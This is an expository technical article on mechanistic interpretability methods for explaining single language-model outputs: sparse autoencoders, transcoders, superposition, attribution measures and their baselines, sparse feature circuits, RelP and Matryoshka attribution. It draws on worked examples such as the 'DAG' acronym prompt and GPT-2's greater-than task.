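# Attribution graphs and feature circuits: explaining single outputs of language models

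## Features, dictionaries and the parts of a transformer

Attribution graphs and feature circuits are methods for explaining how a language model arrived at a single output. They come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to describe the computation inside a neural network in terms people can follow. A language model takes in text split into tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation) and assigns a score to every token that might come next. Researchers can record every number the model computes, but they can learn very little from the raw numbers. The methods therefore rewrite these numbers as a small set of active *features*, then trace how those features affect one another and the output. A feature is a learned direction in the model's internal vectors, with an activation that is zero on most inputs. People can interpret many features.

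In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues gave an 18-layer language model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model continued with "DAG". The acronym is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have remembered it.

In a feature-level explanation, features active on the word "Digital" activate other features, at the end of the prompt, that promote a D in the right position in the acronym. "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G. All of these activate a group of "say DAG" features, which raise the score of the token DAG. Features for being inside an acronym, and for an acronym that starts with N, also promote DAG. Researchers label a feature by looking at many texts on which it is active and naming what those texts have in common, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The word "National"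 has almost no influence in this account. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model's attention goes, which their method does not explain. This gap results from how a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, is built.

### The residual stream, MLP layers and logits

A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, the *residual stream*. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for that token. Each layer then consists of an attention part and an MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") part, and each part computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the update at layer $l$ and position $t$ as

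$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\big(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\big)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads of the layer. Nothing ever overwrites the stream. At any depth it is the plain sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added, which is why one can ask how much each earlier part contributed to what a later part receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own.

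After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one number, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The unembedding is linear, so the logit of "DAG" also splits into a sum of contributions. Normalisation complicates this, because the model rescales the stream's vector before a layer uses it, by a factor that depends on the vector itself. The methods for single prompts hold this factor fixed at the value it took on the prompt.

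An MLP layer processes each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. The nonlinearity makes MLPs hard to trace because the effect of changing one part of the input depends on the rest of the input. MLP neurons also have to share the stream's dimensions. A typical layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by Elhage and colleagues' count, about 100 neurons per dimension have written to the stream halfway through a 50-layer model.

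### Where a head attends and what it copies

Only attention moves information from one position to another. An attention head at position $i$ takes a weighted average over the current and earlier positions $j$, transforms it linearly and adds it to the stream:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\big(x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x\big)$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ form the *attention pattern*, which describes where the head attends. The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine this pattern and make up the *QK circuit*. The value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, make up the *OV circuit*, which determines what the head moves from the positions it attends to.

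An attention head's QK and OV circuits are separate, which causes a small failure that Elhage and colleagues describe in one-layer models. Suppose one head helps the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit makes the positions of "in" and "at" attend back to "keep". The OV circuit makes attention to "keep" raise the scores of "mind" and "bay". Since the OV circuit's effect doesn't depend on which word is attending, the same head must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

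Because of this separation, one can record a model's attention patterns in one run, then run the model again with those patterns frozen. Nearly everything later depends on this technique. In a model that has only attention layers, freezing the patterns makes the logits a linear function of the tokens, so one can read off each token's contribution. Frozen patterns show what information moved between positions, but not why a head attended there. If "National" affects the output by changing where a head attends, an analysis with frozen patterns will miss that effect.

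### Neurons and superposition

Once attention is frozen, the MLPs remain to be explained. Some of their neurons, the obvious units of explanation, respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in a well-known vision model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. A reader who knows that one of them was active learns rather little about what the model was doing.

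The usual explanation is *superposition*, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks store features as directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. If most features are inactive most of the time, interference is rare, and a nonlinear function can filter much of it out.

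In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example. Two features each take the value 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the network stores both in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Taking $\max(0, h)$ recovers the first feature and $\max(0, -h)$ the second. Both readings are correct unless the two features are active together, which happens with probability $p^2$, or one input in ten thousand at $p = 0.01$. A purely linear readout never explains more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. Three features can also be stored in two dimensions, at angles of 120 degrees. If only one is active, with value $t$, the readout gives $t$ for that feature and $-t/2$ for the other two, and setting negative values to zero makes the recovery exact. If all three are equally active, they cancel, and the stored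 result is the same as when none is active.

Networks do learn such arrangements, at least small networks trained on artificial data. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the networks kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, the networks stored more of them, in overlapping directions. Polysemantic neurons in a large model are weaker evidence of overlap because, as Shi and colleagues point out, rotating two perpendicular features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, even though the features remain perpendicular.

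### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, the neurons will not reveal them, and some other procedure has to find them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a wide, shallow network trained on a model's recorded activations. For an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries it computes

$$a(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

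The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the activation rule $\sigma$ produce $M$ feature activations, with $M$ much larger than $n$. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per feature, which gives the direction that feature contributes, and sums the columns weighted by the feature activations. These columns form the *dictionary*. Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, so the SAE learns to reproduce its input, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps the number of active features small. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, an early demonstration, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

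Three activation rules are in common use. Writing $z$ for a feature's value before the rule applies:

- ReLU: $\max(0, z)$, so every positive value passes.
- TopK: the $k$ largest values pass and all others become zero.
- JumpReLU: $z$ passes unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold $\theta > 0$, and otherwise becomes zero.

The choice of activation function matters because a feature that is absent often still gives a small positive $z$. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the bias removes them, but also lowers the activation of every feature that is present. The penalty usually used with ReLU, the sum of all activations, reduces those activations further. A threshold determines whether a feature is active without changing how strongly it activates. TopK has a similar effect and lets the researcher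 set the number of active features directly, but it forces the same number on simple and complicated inputs.

These dictionaries can be very large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. Measured against deleting the activation outright, its reconstruction preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. But when the reconstruction replaced the real activation, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model with a tenth of its training compute. The second figure seems more informative, because deleting the activation damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction does well by comparison. The size of a dictionary is not a count of the model's features, since the researcher picks the size and many entries may overlap.

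### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activity at one place in the model, but not how the model computes the activity at the next place from it. Tracing how a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it still requires following the effect through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

A *transcoder* gets around this by standing in for the MLP itself. It has the same encoder, activation rule and decoder as an SAE, but a different target:

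$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{loss} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|a(x)\|_1$$

Here $x$ is the input of the MLP layer, and the transcoder learns to reproduce the layer's output. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly an input activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the stream. Between one transcoder's output and a later transcoder's encoder there are no MLP neurons left to trace, only additions and frozen attention. (The cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues used for the DAG example, has features that write to the MLP outputs of several layers.)

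Transcoder features seem about as interpretable as SAE features, but the evidence on accuracy conflicts. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random features of each kind from one layer of the model Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They found 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, which is no real difference at that sample size. They also found transcoders at least as accurate as SAEs at the same sparsity. However, Shi and colleagues report that the team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, found transcoders strictly worse across six layers. The results may conflict because each team tuned its own method better.

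### Circuits for one input, for a task and for all inputs

A *circuit* is a part of the model's computation graph that is responsible for some behaviour. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give the standard form. The model is a graph $G$ whose nodes are components and whose edges are direct causal connections, and a circuit $C$ is a subgraph of it. The nodes may be whole attention heads and MLP layers, or single features. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, that is, they set those components to zero or to a reference value, and measure how much of the behaviour survives:

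$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a measure of behaviour, such as the gap between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, and $\varnothing$ is the model with the circuit ablated along with everything else. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on $m$.

The DAG explanation is *local*, meaning that it covers only one prompt. A *task circuit* covers a set of similar prompts, such as a few hundred addition problems. The usual method is to score every edge on every prompt, average each edge's scores across prompts, and keep the smallest set of top-scoring edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally 80% or more.

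Averaging assumes that the model handles all the prompts in the same way, and Rai and colleagues show that this assumption can fail badly. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they mixed addition prompts with prompts that ask which object is in which box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness score of −0.17 on the box prompts, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks clearly use different mechanisms. Yet a single circuit drawn from the mixture scored 0.92 and 0.70, as good as or better than the separate circuits on their own tasks, so its high faithfulness did not reveal that it contained two mechanisms.

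The same can happen within what a person would call one task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject of four tasks and tested whether a circuit found on one variant still worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction only for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that variant and 0.27 on retrieving the eighth. The 86 one-way cases are ambiguous because one mechanism may contain the other. Even so, a task circuit is better read as a summary than as the single mechanism behind the task.

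A *global* account would hold for every input. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate why one might want it with a feature for Polish surnames that, on one prompt, activates some later feature. One can't tell from a single prompt whether English surnames would activate the later feature too, or whether the Polish surname feature is sometimes active when the later one is not. With transcoders, the direct contribution of one feature to a later one at the same position is the product of the earlier feature's activation, which changes with the input, and a connection strength, which depends only on the weights. Reading the connection strengths alone would give the global account.

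*Circuit Insights* (2025) compares Gemma 2 2B's graph for the prompt "The team completed all" with the weights for the same features. In this graph, the largest contribution to one layer-18 feature came from the embedding of "all" (+60.67), and the next largest came from a layer-0 feature (+8.39). The link from the layer-0 feature also appeared in the weights. Other edges in the graph depended on the preceding words and appear only when the model runs on actual text.

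## Measuring what one feature contributes

In the graph for "The team completed all", the embedding of "all" contributed +60.67 to a later feature. Researchers can calculate such contributions in several ways, and the results can disagree completely, even for the same feature on the same prompt. Ablation, gradient times activation and integrated gradients each measure the effect of changing a feature. Any of the three can also measure the direct effect, which counts only some of the paths through the model.

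### Ablation, gradients and integrated gradients

All three need a metric and a baseline. The metric $m$ is a single number that summarises the model's output, such as the log-probability of "is" minus that of "are". The baseline $a'$, often zero, is the value that stands for the absence of a feature whose activation is $a$.

An *ablation* overwrites the feature with its baseline value, lets the rest of the model run as usual, and measures how far the metric falls:

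$$E(a) = m(x) - m\big(x \mid \text{do}(a = a')\big)$$

Researchers usually call it activation patching when they replace a feature's value with a baseline value from a run on another prompt. Measuring each component's effect takes a separate run of the model, which is practical for a hundred attention heads but slow for tens of thousands of features.

*Gradient times activation* avoids the extra runs. The gradient $\partial m/\partial a$ is the rate at which the metric changes when $a$ changes slightly, and multiplying it by the distance to the baseline gives an estimate of the ablation effect:

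$$G(a) = (a - a')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

When the baseline comes from another prompt, this method is called *attribution patching*. One backward pass gives the gradients for every feature, so the whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many features there are. However, the method assumes that the metric changes linearly between $a'$ and $a$.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a simple case where this assumption fails. The function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, so gradient times activation gives $x$ no credit for the increase. Their alternative, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values:

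$$\text{IG}_i = (a_i - a_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\big(a' + t\,(a - a')\big)\,dt$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ without a subscript are the lists of all features' values, so all features move together as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The scores of all features add up to the total change in the metric, $m(a) - m(a')$. This property is called completeness. In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over a few steps.

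### Two worked examples

Suppose two features, $a$ and $b$, both have the value 1, with a baseline of zero. The output $y = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ behaves like a logical AND, since it is 1 only if both features are present. The output $y = \min(a + b, 1)$ behaves like an OR, since either feature is enough to make it 1.

| Measure, with $a = b = 1$ | $y = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | $y = \min(a+b, 1)$ |
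|---|---|---|
| Ablating one feature | 1 each | 0 each |
| Gradient times activation | 1 each | 0 each |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Restoring one feature, starting with both at zero | 0 each | 1 each |

For integrated gradients, both features equal $t$ along the path. The AND function becomes $\text{ReLU}(2t - 1)$, and its gradient with respect to $a$ is 0 in the first half of the path and 1 in the second, which averages to 0.5. The OR function becomes $\min(2t, 1)$, and its gradient is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second.

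Ablation correctly measures the effect of removing one feature. Removing either feature destroys the output in the AND case and makes no difference in the OR case. But the scores do not add up to the output, since they total 2 for AND and 0 for OR. Someone who discarded every feature with an ablation score of zero would discard both OR features and lose the output.

Gradient times activation is accurate for small changes around the values on the prompt. It matches ablation here only because each function is linear in $a$ between 0 and 1 when $b$ is held at 1.

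Integrated gradients give the two features scores that sum to 1, which is the correct total, and features with identical roles get equal shares. But the scores are the same for AND and OR, so we cannot tell from them whether the output needs both features or just one.

The result also depends on which features change along the path. If only $a$ changes and $b$ stays at 1, integrating the gradient gives exactly the ablation effect of $a$. Integrated gradients can therefore approximate the effect of ablating one feature or divide a joint effect among several, depending on the path.

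Even when both features move, the straight line is only one possible path. If $a$ rises to 1 first and $b$ follows, the AND output rises only while $b$ does, so $b$ gets all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line with axioms. One of these axioms is that features with identical roles and values should get equal credit. Averaging over every order in which the features could appear also satisfies this axiom, but can give different scores. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, while the average over orders gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result seems somewhat subjective.

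Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies such axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supplied new proofs. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

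### Direct and indirect effects

A feature can affect the output directly, by adding to the residual stream that the unembedding maps to logits, and indirectly, by changing later features. Suppose the output is $y = a + c$, where $a = 1$ and $c$ is a later feature equal to $3a$. Ablating $a$ lowers $y$ by 4, 1 directly and 3 through $c$. If instead $c = -a$, ablating $a$ leaves $y$ unchanged, because the direct effect of 1 and the indirect effect of −1 cancel.

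To measure the direct effect of a node $u$ on a later node $d$, one changes $u$ while holding every node $M$ between them at its value on the prompt:

$$D(u \to d) = d(x) - d\big(x \mid \text{do}(u = u',\; M = M(x))\big)$$

In the AND and OR examples, nothing lies between the features and the output, so the direct effect equals the ablation effect. If a link is linear, ablation, gradient times activation and integrated gradients all give the same value for its direct effect. Transcoders with frozen attention make the links between features exactly linear. An indirect effect is harder to estimate, partly because an ablation can switch on later features that were inactive on the original prompt.

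### How the baseline changes the scores

Researchers mostly use one of three baselines: zero, the feature's average over a dataset, or its value on a contrasting prompt. The choice of baseline can change the scores as much as the choice of measure. In the AND example, suppose the contrasting prompt has $a = 0$ but $b = 1$. Then $a$ scores 1 and $b$ scores 0 under all three measures, even integrated gradients, which gave each 0.5 before. In the OR example, both scores become 0 because the output is the same on both prompts.

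If a feature's contribution is measured by comparing the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", a feature that is equally active on any noun gets no credit, even if the model could not predict a verb without it. With a baseline of zero, this feature might get a high score. Comparing the prompts explains why the model gave "is" a higher probability than "are", while the zero baseline also includes whatever made a verb likely.

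Using an average as the baseline keeps what a task's prompts have in common and removes what is specific to one of them. Zero is a natural baseline for a sparse feature, which is inactive on most inputs. For a whole layer's output, zero may be a value the model never produces, so the damage from this ablation may be partly due to the unusual input. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same concern about tests that alter the pixels of an image.

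### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied these measures to SAE features in Pythia-70M, a small model with six layers. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. They then rewrote each activation vector as

$$x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon(x)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction from its active features and $\varepsilon$ is the part that the SAE failed to reproduce, which accounted for 1–15% of the variance. Because the error term stays in the sum, the rewritten model computes exactly what the original computes. Every feature at every token position becomes a node, and so does every error term. An error node can show that something outside the dictionary mattered, but not what it was.

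The next step is to score the nodes. Based on the sparsity figures for these SAEs, roughly 1,900 features are active at each token, so ablating them one by one would take thousands of runs even for a short prompt. Attribution patching approximated the true effects well in most places but underestimated them in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, so Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients with ten steps. They call the estimated quantity an "indirect effect" because a feature lies between the prompt and the output, but it includes both the direct and the indirect effects defined above. They kept the nodes whose scores exceeded a threshold in absolute value, so a circuit can also include features that favour the wrong answer.

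The score of an edge estimates how much a change in the earlier node $u$ affects the metric by way of the later node $d$:

$$\text{score}(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\;\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\;(u - u')$$

When $u$ is in the residual stream at one layer and $d$ is in the residual stream at the next, part of $\partial d/\partial u$ comes from paths through attention and MLP nodes that have their own edges. The method subtracts the product of the gradients along each of these paths, leaving the direct part. A second threshold then removes weak edges.

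Finally, the method averages the scores over a task's examples. If all the prompts follow a template, it averages each position separately, so the same feature on the subject and on the verb counts as two nodes. Otherwise, it first sums a feature's scores over all positions, so the circuit doesn't show where in the text the feature mattered.

Averaging can merge different mechanisms, as in the mixed circuits of Rai and colleagues, but feature labels make this easier to notice. Marks and colleagues also clustered text automatically and built circuits for thousands of clusters. One cluster contained places where the model predicts "to". Its circuit had two mechanisms for this seemingly single behaviour, one for words that "to" can follow directly, as in "excited to", and one for objects, as in "asked us to".

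### Results on subject-verb agreement

The main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should give "does" a higher probability than "do", because the subject is "athlete". Each prompt was paired with another that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.

Marks and colleagues measured a circuit's faithfulness by setting the nodes outside it to their average values at each position, so even the empty circuit retained general information about the task. They also measured *completeness*, the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, which should be close to 0. (It is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.) The two scores detect different mistakes. In the OR example, a circuit with only one of the two features is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because the feature left outside would also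 produce the full output.

Fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas explaining half of it took around 1,500 neurons. Ablating a few feature nodes destroyed performance on the task, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons. For one of the agreement tasks, machine learning researchers rated the interpretability of the top features at 62 out of 100, compared with 30 for the top neurons.

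The comparison of sizes somewhat overstates the features' advantage. An error node stands for a whole vector, so it can carry far more information than one neuron, and removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged the circuits. The scores also leave out the first layers, because the features there respond to specific words that might not recur in the test prompts. Some circuits do much worse than the average. The one that the researchers drew and labelled for agreement across a relative clause had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, which means it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour. It shows a plausible mechanism in which some features detect the subject's number, while others detect the clause boundary and help carry the number information past it.

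### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

In a more practical test, Marks and colleagues examined whether people could use a circuit to change what a model relies on. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On a balanced test set, it identified the profession correctly in only 61.9% of cases, and its output matched the person's gender in 87.4%.

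The researchers built a circuit for the classifier, this time with a baseline of zero because there were no contrasting prompts. They read through its 67 features, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, and ablated those. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Retraining the classifier on the same biased data, with the features still ablated, raised accuracy to 93.1%, about the same as the 93.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data.

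The result seems to depend on using features rather than neurons. The researchers could not interpret the neurons well enough to repeat the procedure with them. Even when they used the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons most responsible for gender, accuracy reached only 75.5%. But the experiment was an easy case for human judgement, because the researchers had built the cue into the data and knew what to look for.

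### Relevance patching

Integrated gradients are more accurate than attribution patching, but slower. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching (RelP), which was designed to get similar accuracy at the speed of attribution patching. It keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining neural networks.

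RelP differs from the ordinary gradient in how its backward pass treats nonlinear steps. GELU, a common activation function, multiplies its input $z$ by a factor $\Phi(z)$ between 0 and 1. The ordinary gradient includes the effect of $z$ on this factor, while RelP treats the factor as a constant. RelP also treats the scaling factor in normalisation as a constant, and where a model multiplies two signals together, it splits the credit equally between them.

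Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts, in which the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. The figures are correlations with the measured effects:

| Model and component | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, MLP outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| GPT-2 Small, MLP outputs | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Small, attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |
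| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B, MLP outputs | 0.471 | 0.622 |

RelP's gains are largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, and small for attention in most models. Its results are weakest for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so it is unclear how well it would work at larger scales. On the agreement tasks in Pythia-70M, RelP's feature circuits were about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients.

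Before RelP, Sundararajan and colleagues argued that two networks that compute the same function should get the same scores, a requirement that relevance propagation can violate. For example, a network can compute the OR of two features as $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$. When both features equal 1, RelP's rule gives each a score of 0, because the ReLU is off. Another network can compute OR as $a + b$ times a factor that equals 1/2 on this input, and each feature then scores 0.5 if the factor is held constant. RelP's scores thus depend partly on conventions that only tests against real interventions can justify.

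*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses RelP to explain single prompts. It builds its graphs by multiplying each unit's activation by RelP's modified gradient of the top few logits.

### Matryoshka attribution

All of these methods calculate scores from a formula. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn them instead, by training directly for the purpose that the scores usually serve, which is to choose what to keep in a circuit. Every component starts with a score $s_i$ of zero. Each training step then works as follows:

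1. Draw a random budget $k$, the number of components to keep.
2. Give each component a weight $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$ between 0 and 1, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $c_k$ is a constant chosen so that the weights add up to $k$.
3. Run the model with each component's output replaced by a mixture, $\alpha_i$ parts its own value and $1 - \alpha_i$ parts its value on a contrasting prompt.
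4. Adjust the scores to improve the metric.

Because $k$ varies, one set of scores has to work for circuits of every size, each nested inside the next. After one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are integrated gradients with extra weight on the middle of the path, minus their average. With further training, the scores also reflect how components work in combination.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests such rankings by keeping the top-scoring components as the circuit, replacing the rest with their values on the contrasting prompt, and measuring faithfulness. Its main score is the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows from 0.1% to 100% of the components. Matryoshka attribution leads the public leaderboard with 5.6, followed by the next entry at 1.95.

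A score of 5.6 does not mean a more accurate explanation, however. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. Faithfulness has no upper limit here, because a circuit can leave out components that favour the wrong answer and so prefer the right one much more strongly than the full model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and add a second metric, *compactness*, which measures how often the right answer still beats the alternative, with more weight on small circuits. Their results for whole attention heads and MLP layers, averaged over 12 combinations of task and model, look quite different on the two metrics:

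| Method | Area under faithfulness curve | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring one component at a time | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Ablating one component at a time | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Matryoshka attribution barely beats integrated gradients on compactness. With its default settings, it does worse on circuits made of edges (the case the 5.6 comes from), scoring 0.83 against about 0.93 for integrated gradients. It leads by a wide margin on SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, where its areas on eight tasks are between 4.0 and 8.3 and those of integrated gradients are between 0.9 and 1.6, but the same caution about values above 1 applies.

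In the table, RelP improves on the plain gradient but falls well short of integrated gradients. Its score rises from 0.72 to 0.85 if gradients can also pass through the attention patterns, as they did in the experiments of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues. So although RelP matched integrated gradients in Pythia-70M, it may not do so in larger models and on other tasks.

Single ablations, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used as the standard for judging RelP, do not give the best ranking either, probably because a component with a backup looks unimportant when only that component is removed, as in the OR example. Restoring one component at a time misses components that work only in combination, as in the AND example. Here it does little better than a random order, which scores about 0.25.

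Matryoshka attribution learns one ranking from many pairs of prompts, so it describes a task rather than a single output. Arora and colleagues suggest training another model to predict scores for individual examples but leave this to future work.

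## Building the attribution graph of one prompt

An attribution graph shows, for a single prompt, how much each active feature directly adds to each later feature and to the output. With SAE features, these amounts have no single right value, because an MLP layer usually lies between one feature and the next. For example, a neuron might compute $\text{ReLU}(z + v - 1)$, where $z$ is the activation of an earlier feature and $v$ is the rest of the input. If $z = 1$ and $v = 1$, the neuron is on, and its output rises as fast as $z$ does. If instead $v = -1$, the neuron is off, and a small change in $z$ has no effect. The same two features can therefore have a strong connection on one prompt and none on another.

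### An edge as activation times weight

In 2024, two teams used transcoders to get around this problem. Dunefsky and colleagues derive the connection between two transcoder features as follows. A feature $i'$ in layer $l'$ has the activation

$$\text{ReLU}\big(f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')} \cdot x_{\text{mid}}^{(l')} + b\big)$$

where $f_{\text{enc}}$ is its encoder vector and $b$ its bias. If the feature is active, the ReLU changes nothing and can be ignored. The stream $x_{\text{mid}}$ is a sum of everything that earlier components added, so the dot product splits into one term per component. If a transcoder stands in for the MLP of an earlier layer $l$, that layer's term splits again, into one term per feature:

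$$\underbrace{z^{(l,i)}}_{\text{changes with the input}}\;\underbrace{\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{(l,i)} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')}\big)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

An edge along the residual stream is thus the source's activation times a fixed weight. If the weight is 0.5, the source contributes 2 on a prompt where its activation is 4, and 0.5 on a prompt where its activation is 1. The derivation leaves out the bias $b$, which doesn't come from any source.

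Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reached the same result in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* and called it edge invariance. They argue that if the main contributor to a feature becomes active on a new prompt, we can largely expect the feature to become active again, unless other features with negative weights are also active.

A transcoder has nearly the same shape as the MLP it replaces, including a nonlinear function in the middle. But as Ge and colleagues explain, a transcoder's hidden units are themselves the sparse features that people want to interpret. The nonlinearity therefore applies inside a node of the graph, where it determines whether the feature is active, rather than on the path between two nodes.

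When the source is at an earlier token, an attention head has to carry its contribution. With the attention weight $A_{ts}$ from the target's position $t$ to the source's position $s$ held fixed, this step is linear too:

$$z^{(l,i)}\;A_{ts}\;\Big(f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')} \cdot W_O W_V\, f_{\text{dec}}^{(l,i)}\Big)$$

Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature and find its largest contributors, then the largest contributors to each of those, and so on. At every step they keep only the most important sources, which leaves a small graph of paths that lead to the feature.

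### Greater-than and citations in GPT-2

They tested the method on a task that Michael Hanna and two colleagues had already studied. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 37. Hanna and his colleagues had found that the MLP in layer 10 plays an important role, and had analyzed it neuron by neuron.

Dunefsky and colleagues first traced a single prompt and found layer-10 features that received their input from earlier features through one attention head in layer 9. They then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and picked out the layer-10 features whose activation varied most. The strongest inputs to these features came from layer-0 features that respond to two-digit numbers. The layer-10 features raised the scores of later years and lowered those of earlier ones. This suggests a simple mechanism in which a feature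 detects that the first year falls in some range and promotes the years after that range.

The features also gave a shorter description than neurons did. When the researchers ablated all but the top units in layer 10, a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, while it took many more neurons to do as well. But performance dropped sharply when they included the 24th feature, which raised the scores of all years about equally. Even the full transcoder did not recover all of the original model's performance.

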